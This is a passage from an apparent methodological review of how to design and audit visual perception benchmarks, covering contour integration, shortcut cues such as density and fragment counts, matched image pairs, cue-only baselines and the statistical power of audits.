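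For that to work, the two versions should differ only in whether the elements have a direction. The article doesn't state that they contain equal numbers of elements, equal amounts of ink, or elements in the same positions. It defines the levels as percentages of a maximum, and the maximum number that fits along an outline without overlap could differ between segments and dots. A segment three times as long as a dot is wide covers three times as much of the outline, so some of the advantage of segments could come from showing more of the object.

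Density could also help to identify the category. If every object at a given level has the same number of elements, the elements lie closer together on a small banana than on a sewing machine with a long outline. If the number depends on the length of the outline, the number itself is a cue. This matters most for the trained classifiers, which could learn such differences from their 120 examples. A baseline given only the number of elements and their average spacing would measure how well these cues alone predict the category.

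Even with perfect matching, an advantage for segments would show only that direction helps. A program could count the directions in an image without joining any segments, and an image with many horizontal and vertical segments is more likely to show a sewing machine than a banana. In people, the advantage of segments was almost the same at every level, whereas one might expect joining to help most when neighbouring elements are close together. This hints that joining doesn't fully explain the advantage. Turning each segment by 90 degrees in place, as in the "ladders" of the Gabor experiments, would make joining harder while preserving number, position, ink and almost all the information about direction.

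Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that networks with a larger integration bias were more accurate overall, and concluded that integration explains human-level performance. But the two measures are bound to be related because they are calculated from the same scores. Suppose that every network's above-chance accuracy on dots is 80% of its above-chance accuracy on segments. A weak network might score 10 points above chance on segments and 8 on dots, a bias of 2, while a strong one scores 50 and 40, a bias of 10. The more accurate network then has the larger bias, although both work the same way.

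In a more direct test, the researchers trained small networks on ordinary photographs and fragmented versions of them. The networks got better at fragmented objects and slightly worse at photographs, and they favoured shape over texture more than a network trained for that purpose. But networks trained on dots also developed this preference, so it doesn't depend on learning to join directed segments. Adding complete outlines instead of fragmented images had little effect.

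GPT-4o's success shows that at least one vision-language model can recognise an object from pieces of its outline. This is compatible with the same model's failure on the mazes, because a few characteristic pieces may be enough to suggest a boot even if others are wrong or missing, whereas closing a single passage in a maze can change the answer.

### Controls for counts, near misses and area

Researchers testing whether models can assign features to the right object have developed controls that would also suit contour tasks. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed one target among 10 to 50 distractors. The target is a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which gives six possible answers. The researchers trained small classifiers on the features of a fixed image encoder,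 so this isn't a zero-shot test.

Each image also contains one to three "lures" of each of three types: the target's shape in a wrong colour, the other target shape in a wrong colour, and the target's colour in a wrong shape. These should stop a classifier from reacting to any circle or anything red, but they leave a count cue. No other distractor is a circle or an upright triangle, so the target's shape occurs two to four times and the other target shape one to three times. A program that names the more common shape, and guesses when they are equally common, is right in seven cases out of nine, or 78%. The target's colour also tends to be overrepresented.

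A classifier given the encoder's features averaged over the whole image behaved much like such a program. It was right 66% of the time with 10 to 19 distractors and 45% of the time with 40 or more, compared with 17% for guessing. Its accuracy rose by 28 points when the number of lures with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 25 points when the number with the other shape increased from one to three.

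The researchers then made matched pairs by exchanging the target's colour or shape with that of another object. This changes the correct answer but not the positions, the number of objects, or the totals of each colour and shape. A program that relies on totals gives the same answer to both images, so it never gets a whole pair right. The averaging classifier got both images right in 3.5% of pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing. A classifier that learned which parts of the image to attend to got both right in 93.5% of pairs.

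Varying the number of distractors was not enough to block the shortcut, because the total number of each shape still correlated with the right answer. The matched pairs revealed the shortcut and showed that the encoder had represented the target, but averaging had obscured it. Averaging over the encoder's 729 patches shrinks a change in four of them to about half a percent of its original size. A low score from an averaged summary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

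When the task is to decide whether a target is present, the images without one need *near misses*, which are distractors that together have all the target's features, though no single distractor combines them. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that near misses reveal, in which a model reports a red circle when the image contains a red square and a green circle. If the images without a red circle contained nothing red, a model could answer by checking for the colour. In contour detection, amoeba clutter provides near misses in the form of small groups of aligned fragments.

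Near misses have to be equally common in both kinds of image, or their number becomes a cue. They also have to confuse the model under test. Savietto and colleagues found that a model made more errors in visual search, or became less confident, as its internal representations of the objects grew more similar. Two test sets with the same number of near misses can therefore differ in difficulty for reasons a designer wouldn't see in the images.

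In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) studied a cue closer to density. They asked four 2026 models which side of an image has more dots, and varied the relation between the number of dots and their total area so that area wouldn't always reveal the answer. The models were right 72% to 87% of the time. How strongly these scores count against a reliance on area depends on how often the side with more dots also had the larger area. If it had the larger area in half of the images and the smaller area in the rest, a model that judged by area would score 50%. If it had the larger area in three quarters of them, that model would score 75%, better than one of the four models. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of image would show whether the models relied on area.

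They also tested whether the question text gave away the answer by training a classifier on the models' internal states for the question alone. The classifier stayed near chance on three of the four basic tasks. It did better on the fourth, naming a partly hidden shape, because the list of options gave some information about the answer. TopoPerception's fixed options avoid this problem.

A harder task combined the others by asking which side had more red circles when some shapes were partly hidden. Xu and colleagues used matched pairs of images with opposite correct answers. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B was right on 52% of single images but got both images right in only 7% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. These figures imply that it gave the same answer to both images in 90% of pairs. The single-image accuracy alone would suggest guessing, but the model was almost ignoring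 the change that reversed the correct answer.

With reasoning, the share of pairs that this model got completely right rose to 57%, and the average for all four models rose from 21% to 62%. The task differs from TopoPerception, but the result is strong evidence against any general rule that reasoning in words harms perception. Gemma-4-12B, the only model whose single-image accuracy fell, reached its output limit before answering in 42% of cases. If those cases were scored as errors, it was right about 94% of the time when it did answer.

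The same scoring would improve TopoPerception. One could close one passage in a maze and open another, so that the class changes but the number of white pixels doesn't. A model would get credit only if it classified both versions correctly. A model that always picks the same option would then score zero instead of 33%, and a program that only counts white pixels would also score zero.

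## Auditing an image set for leaks, and why controls conflict

A designer can equalise the white pixels in a set of mazes only after noticing that their number is a cue. An audit searches an image set for cues that nobody has noticed. For a contour benchmark, it could have four steps:

1. Measure simple properties of every image: the number of dark pixels, fragments and line ends, the average distance from a fragment to its nearest neighbour, and the local density at several scales.
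2. Train a cue-only baseline on each measurement and another on all of them together, and test them on images they haven't seen.
3. Generate a new set with a different random seed and repeat.
4. Change one property at a time in the test images and check whether the model's answers follow it.

Steps 1 to 3 look for available cues. Step 4 tests whether a particular model uses them.

### A worked example with knots

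Mihajlovic and Michieletto (2026) carried out most of this kind of audit on a similar problem in *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification*. The task is to decide whether a closed loop in three dimensions is unknotted or forms a trefoil, the simplest true knot. Earlier networks had classified knots with more than 99% accuracy, but they were trained on loops from physical simulations of flexible chains, which produce a narrow range of shapes.

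Mihajlovic and Michieletto measured properties such as the sum of all distances between points on the loop and the writhe, which is roughly how much the loop coils around itself. Bending a loop changes these properties without changing the knot. They scored each property by its mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing the property reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is 0 for an unrelated property and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with two equally common labels. It also reflects differences in spread, which a comparison of averages would miss.

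In loops simulated at low temperature, writhe scored 0.69, so it revealed the label almost perfectly. The researchers then wrote their own generator, GEOKNOT, which favours shapes that are still rare in the set. This spreads writhe and similar properties widely in both classes, and no property scored above 0.05. They trained simple networks on three kinds of input:

| Image set | Coordinates | Writhe at each pair of points | Simple properties only |
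|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, low temperature | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulation, high temperature | 99.9% | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| GEOKNOT | 49.9% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

The bottom right figure shows that GEOKNOT still leaks, because 62.3% on about 300 test loops is more than four standard errors above guessing. Mihajlovic and Michieletto nevertheless call the correlations in this set effectively zero. Mutual information makes weak cues look negligible because it grows with the square of the advantage over guessing. A yes-or-no cue that is right 62% of the time scores 0.03, and one that is right 52% of the time scores 0.0008. An audit should therefore report accuracy too.

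They also divide the accuracy from simple properties by the accuracy from the full input, and treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of shortcut learning. For the high-temperature coordinates the ratio is 0.83. But useless properties would give a ratio of about 0.5, because guessing is right half of the time. If only accuracy above 50% is counted, the ratio is about two thirds. A ratio of 1 would show that the simple properties are enough to match the network's accuracy, but it wouldn't show that the network uses them.

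### Training the baselines

The baselines should include at least one classifier that can combine measurements in complicated ways. Brown and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, alongside their language model. A random forest trains in seconds and shows which measurements matter, which helps the designer find the fault. On questions about the size of objects, a single feature, the average size of that kind of object, accounted for 97% of the total importance.

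They split the test set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every item had been tested. Both images in a matched pair must stay in the same part, as Xu and colleagues ensured. If a pair is split, a classifier that memorises one image may give its near-identical partner the same label, which is always wrong, and the score could fall below 50% even if the set has a leak.

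Density needs to be measured at several scales because a display can be crowded at one scale and evenly spaced at another. Bertamini, Zito and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering and its effect on perceived clustering, numerosity, and dispersion*, measured crowding in random dot displays within nine different distances of each dot. For each of their measures, the correlation between values at two distances fell quickly as the gap between those distances grew.

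If a cue appears in both the released set and the set generated with a new random seed in step 3, it comes from the generator. If it appears only in the released set, it is an accident of sampling or later filtering. Repeating the measurements on the new set also filters out false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

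An audit can also check whether its baselines are able to find a leak at all. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that had to pass a certification test before the researchers applied them to chest X-rays. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes in one public collection, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. *ShortKit-ML* applies the same principle to numerical data, planting differences of 0 to 2 standard deviations in samples of 200, 1,000 and 5,000. The designer of a contour task could run a similar check by darkening the target images very slightly. If the baseline misses that cue, its failure to find one in the original images is weak evidence that they have no leak.

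### How many images an audit needs

A baseline accuracy of 52% may come from a weak cue or from chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier's accuracy on new samples to test whether two sets of samples come from the same source. If they do, accuracy on n samples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

Suppose a baseline's true accuracy is 52%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% "power") and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no leak. The number of test images needed is

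n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

Here 1.96 is the z-value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the z-value for 80% power. A one-sided test, which counts only scores above 50% as a leak, requires about 3,860 images. If the true accuracy were 51%, the two-sided test would require about 19,600, because halving the advantage over chance quadruples the number of images.

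An audit of a few hundred images can't rule out a small leak. With 300 images, the chance of detecting a cue that is right 52% of the time is only about 10%. The cue would have to be right 58% of the time for that chance to reach 80%. A 52% cue is weak, but 25 independent ones together would be right 60% of the time.

Comparing a measurement's average between the two classes takes fewer images than testing accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each image falls. If the measurement follows bell curves of equal width in both classes, about 3,100 images are enough to detect the same leak.

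Checks on single displays have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Generation and Detection of Alignments in Gabor Patterns* (Blusseau and Grompone von Gioi, 2016) describes a program that hides a straight row of Gabor elements among others. The program divides each display into cells, one around each element, so that crowded elements have small cells. It then tests whether the cells of the row differ in average area from those of the background. This catches bad displays, such as one with nine of its 100 elements in the row, where the test gave p = 0.013 and the row was fairly easy to see even though its elements had random orientations.

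A high p-value is less informative. For an earlier set of displays, experimenters generated ten candidates for each display and kept the one with the highest p-value, usually above 0.6. Suppose the cells in a row of nine are on average a fifth of a standard deviation larger than the other 91. A typical display would have a p-value of about 0.57, which looks fine, but over 1,000 displays the same difference would be about 18 standard errors from zero. Equal average areas also don't hide regular spacing. With 100 elements in a 500-pixel display, the program places the row's elements exactly 44 pixels apart, while distances in the background vary.

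### What a failed baseline leaves open

Even an audit with millions of images covers only the cues and classifiers that the designer tried. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this by adding a code word to each sentence in a set of sentence pairs, so that the two words together reveal the label. Each code word alone is equally common with every label, so a classifier that reads only one sentence cannot exploit it, but one that reads both can be right every time.

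The same could happen in a contour task. Suppose images have either 50 or 70 fragments, on a light or a dark background. Targets have 50 fragments on light or 70 on dark, and non-targets have the other two combinations. Neither fragment count nor background shade alone distinguishes targets from non-targets. A weighted sum of the two classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a small decision tree classifies all four.

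The high-temperature knots probably contain cues of this hidden kind. Simple properties gave 83.1% accuracy and coordinates gave 99.9%, but networks trained on the coordinates of simulated loops fell to about 50% on GEOKNOT. They had presumably learned something about the simulated shapes that wasn't on the researchers' list. Networks trained on writhe at each pair of points still reached about 70% there, so some of what they learned carried over.

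One response is to use networks such as BagNet to search for cues. *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models* extends this idea to a collection of models that tend to learn different kinds of rule, and uses the collection to build a topological image set it describes as shortcut-free. A varied collection is less likely to miss a shortcut than one baseline, but it can't reveal a rule that none of its models learns. Brown and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on what a better classifier could exploit.

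### Changing one property at a time

A designer can test whether a model uses a cue by comparing its accuracy on three test sets, as in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021). In one experiment, 30% of the training photographs had a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The test photographs had a line in the usual colour for their class, a line in the opposite colour, or no line. For a contour task, the three sets could have denser targets, denser non-targets, and targets and non-targets of equal density. A model that ignores density should do about equally well on all three.

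The alteration has to be specific, because one edit can change several cues. Adding a fragment changes the fragment count, the number of line ends, the amount of ink and the local density. Thickening the lines changes the amount of ink but hardly affects the other cues. Moving a fragment changes local density but not the fragment count. Cutting a small gap in a long fragment adds a fragment and two line ends but barely changes the amount of ink. No edit can change the number of simple fragments independently of the number of line ends, because each simple fragment has two.

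Mihajlovic and Michieletto's version was less specific. They gradually smoothed unknotted loops that their networks had misclassified as trefoils. In the two examples they show, the classification changed to "unknotted" when the writhe fell below 3. The loops were unknotted throughout, so the networks were responding to something other than knot type. But smoothing also removed crossings and changed the overall shape, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of writhe.

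A designer who can train the model can also change the training set. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* selected chest X-rays, without altering any image, so that patients with and without a disease differed in age by about a decade in some training sets and hardly at all in others. Selecting contour images by density would also avoid editing artefacts, although other properties might change along with density.

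### Three ways to control a cue

Deleting the images that give away the answer can reduce a leak. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions from one benchmark, a fine-tuned model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0. But the filter removed 86% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, which changed what the benchmark measured. They warn that removal can also create new cues, so each round of deletion needs another audit. With generated images, fixing the generator is usually better than deleting images.

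There are three common ways to do that. Suppose an outline has 10 fragments, and non-target images contain only clutter.

| Control of fragment count | Example | What a learner can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on average | Both kinds of image average 60 | A difference in spread, or a combination with another property |
| Equal in every image | Every image has exactly 60 | Whatever had to change to keep the total equal |
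| Random over a wide range | 50 to 150 pieces of clutter, plus the outline in targets | A smaller difference, which grows if the learner can estimate the clutter |

Matching targets and non-targets only on average, as with the brightness of the amoeba images, is the weakest of these controls. Matching them exactly makes the total useless as a cue but can shift the difference to another cue. If every image has 60 fragments and a target's outline uses 10 of them, targets have 50 pieces of clutter and non-targets have 60. If the clutter is placed at random and the outlines never reach a border strip covering a quarter of the image, the strip contains an average of 12.5 fragments in targets and 15 in non-targets. Counting the fragments in the strip then gives an AUC of 0.71.

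Randomising the amount of clutter makes the difference in fragment count harder to detect. If every amount from 50 to 150 is equally likely, a program that counts all fragments is right only 55% of the time, with an AUC of 0.60. But the border strip contains only clutter, so a program can use it to estimate the total amount of clutter and subtract that from the count. This raises the AUC to about 0.66. If the clutter were evenly spread instead of randomly placed, the estimate would be much more accurate and the program could recover most of the cue.

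A matched pair of Gabor displays avoids both problems. When images can't be matched exactly, as with most line drawings, a designer can equalise the most obvious cues across all images and randomise the rest.

### Why controls conflict

Some properties can't all stay constant because they are geometrically related. When elements are evenly spaced along a closed outline, their number times their spacing equals the outline's length. Twelve elements lie 25 pixels apart on a 300-pixel outline but 50 pixels apart on a 600-pixel outline, where keeping the 25-pixel spacing would require 24 elements. A designer can fix both number and spacing only by making every outline the same length, which removes variety that helps to hide other cues.

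Matched pairs stop this conflict from leaking the label, but they don't explain why accuracy differs between easy and hard displays. If accuracy drops on larger outlines with a fixed number of elements, the cause could be either the size or the wider spacing.

*Masking, crowding, and grouping* reports a similar difficulty with rows of three elements. Moving the elements apart also moved some of them further from the point where people fixed their eyes, so the experiment could not separate the effect of spacing from the effect of distance from that point. The researchers planned a follow-up with all contour elements at the same distance from it. They call it notoriously hard to control this distance, the spacing and the density together without creating new confounds.

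### Number, size and density

The best-studied conflict between controls arises when people judge the number of dots in a patch. Number equals density times area, so changing the number means changing density, area, or both. To go from 64 dots to 80, an experimenter has to increase the patch's area by 25%, increase its density by 25%, or increase both by smaller amounts.

In *The computation of relative numerosity, size and density* (Raphael and Morgan, 2016), five people saw two patches of dots, one after the other, for half a second each, and judged which was larger or, in other sessions, which was denser. The patches were irregular polygons because people judge the size of a circle very precisely, which had helped them in earlier experiments on number. In the critical trials, both patches had 64 dots, so the larger one was always less dense.

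People needed bigger differences when the number of dots stayed fixed than when it changed too. The increase was significant in nine of ten comparisons (five people, two judgments). They could still do the task with the number fixed, so they can't have relied on number alone.

One explanation is that people have a separate sense of number, which helps them judge size and density whenever number changes as well. Raphael and Morgan favour another, in which people measure only size and density, and each measure affects the other, so larger patches look denser and denser patches look larger. When a patch gets larger and less dense, the two changes partly cancel. If 30% of the density signal is added to the size signal, equal and opposite changes leave 70% of the size signal, and people need a difference about 1.4 times as large to notice it.

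The two-measure model fitted every person's data better than a model with a third measure for number. However, the main versions of the models had the same number of parameters, which ruled out the usual significance test, and Raphael and Morgan concede that they can't reject a single mechanism for number. Their earlier experiment with circles gave clearer evidence against such a mechanism.

Ross and Burr (2010), in *Vision senses number directly*, defend the opposite view, that number is a basic visual attribute. Anobile, Cicchini and colleagues, in *Connecting Visual Objects Reduces Perceived Numerosity and Density*, restrict the claim to sparse patterns. They joined dots with thin lines, which made moderately dense patterns look less numerous and less dense despite the added ink. In very dense patterns, the effect on number was much weaker, and joined dots looked denser. They conclude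 that people perceive number directly in sparse patterns and rely on density only when dots are too crowded to tell apart.

The result is strong evidence that people don't judge sparse patterns by the amount of ink. It is weaker evidence for a dedicated sense of number, because the number of separate pieces per unit of area would also fall when lines join the dots. Pieces without holes can be counted using only small windows, so sensitivity to connection doesn't by itself require a global mechanism.

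Designers of contour images should check how the elements cluster, even after equalising number, area and average density. Bertamini and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of displays with equal numbers of dots, from 22 to 40, inside equal circles. People still tended to judge the more clustered display as less numerous.

Opposing cues also need to be balanced across trials. In this part of Raphael and Morgan's experiment, the two patches had the same number of dots in half the trials, and the larger or denser patch had more dots in the other half. Someone who judged only by number, and guessed when the numbers were equal, could still be right 75% of the time. To avoid this, a designer of contour images could make targets denser than non-targets in half of the image pairs and less dense in the other half.

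### When controlled images become too strange

Each added control tends to make images less like the ones a model has learned from. A network may fail on a field of Gabor elements because it cannot join contours or because the image is too unusual for it to process.

The knot experiment has this problem because GEOKNOT's loops lack most of the old cues but are also much more tangled. The networks also had only about 1,600 of them for training. Mihajlovic and Michieletto consider this explanation but attribute the networks' failure mainly to the missing cues. Their measurements are consistent with that but don't rule out an effect of tangling. They also report that Vassiliev invariants, which are topological quantities, can be used to classify the loops, so the loops do contain the necessary information.

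Restoring a cue without making the images more familiar would separate the two explanations. One could select equally tangled loops from GEOKNOT so that the unknotted loops have low writhe and the trefoils have high writhe. If a network trained on this selection did well, the unfamiliar shapes alone would not explain its earlier failure. If it still failed, it might be unable to extract even a simple property from such loops.

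For Gabor displays, a designer could add a density cue to equally artificial images in the same way. A simpler check is to draw the contour elements in a different colour and ask the model where they are, or to mark one element and ask for its orientation. A model that can't answer these questions hasn't registered the information it would need to join the elements, so its failure to find the contour is weak evidence about contour integration.
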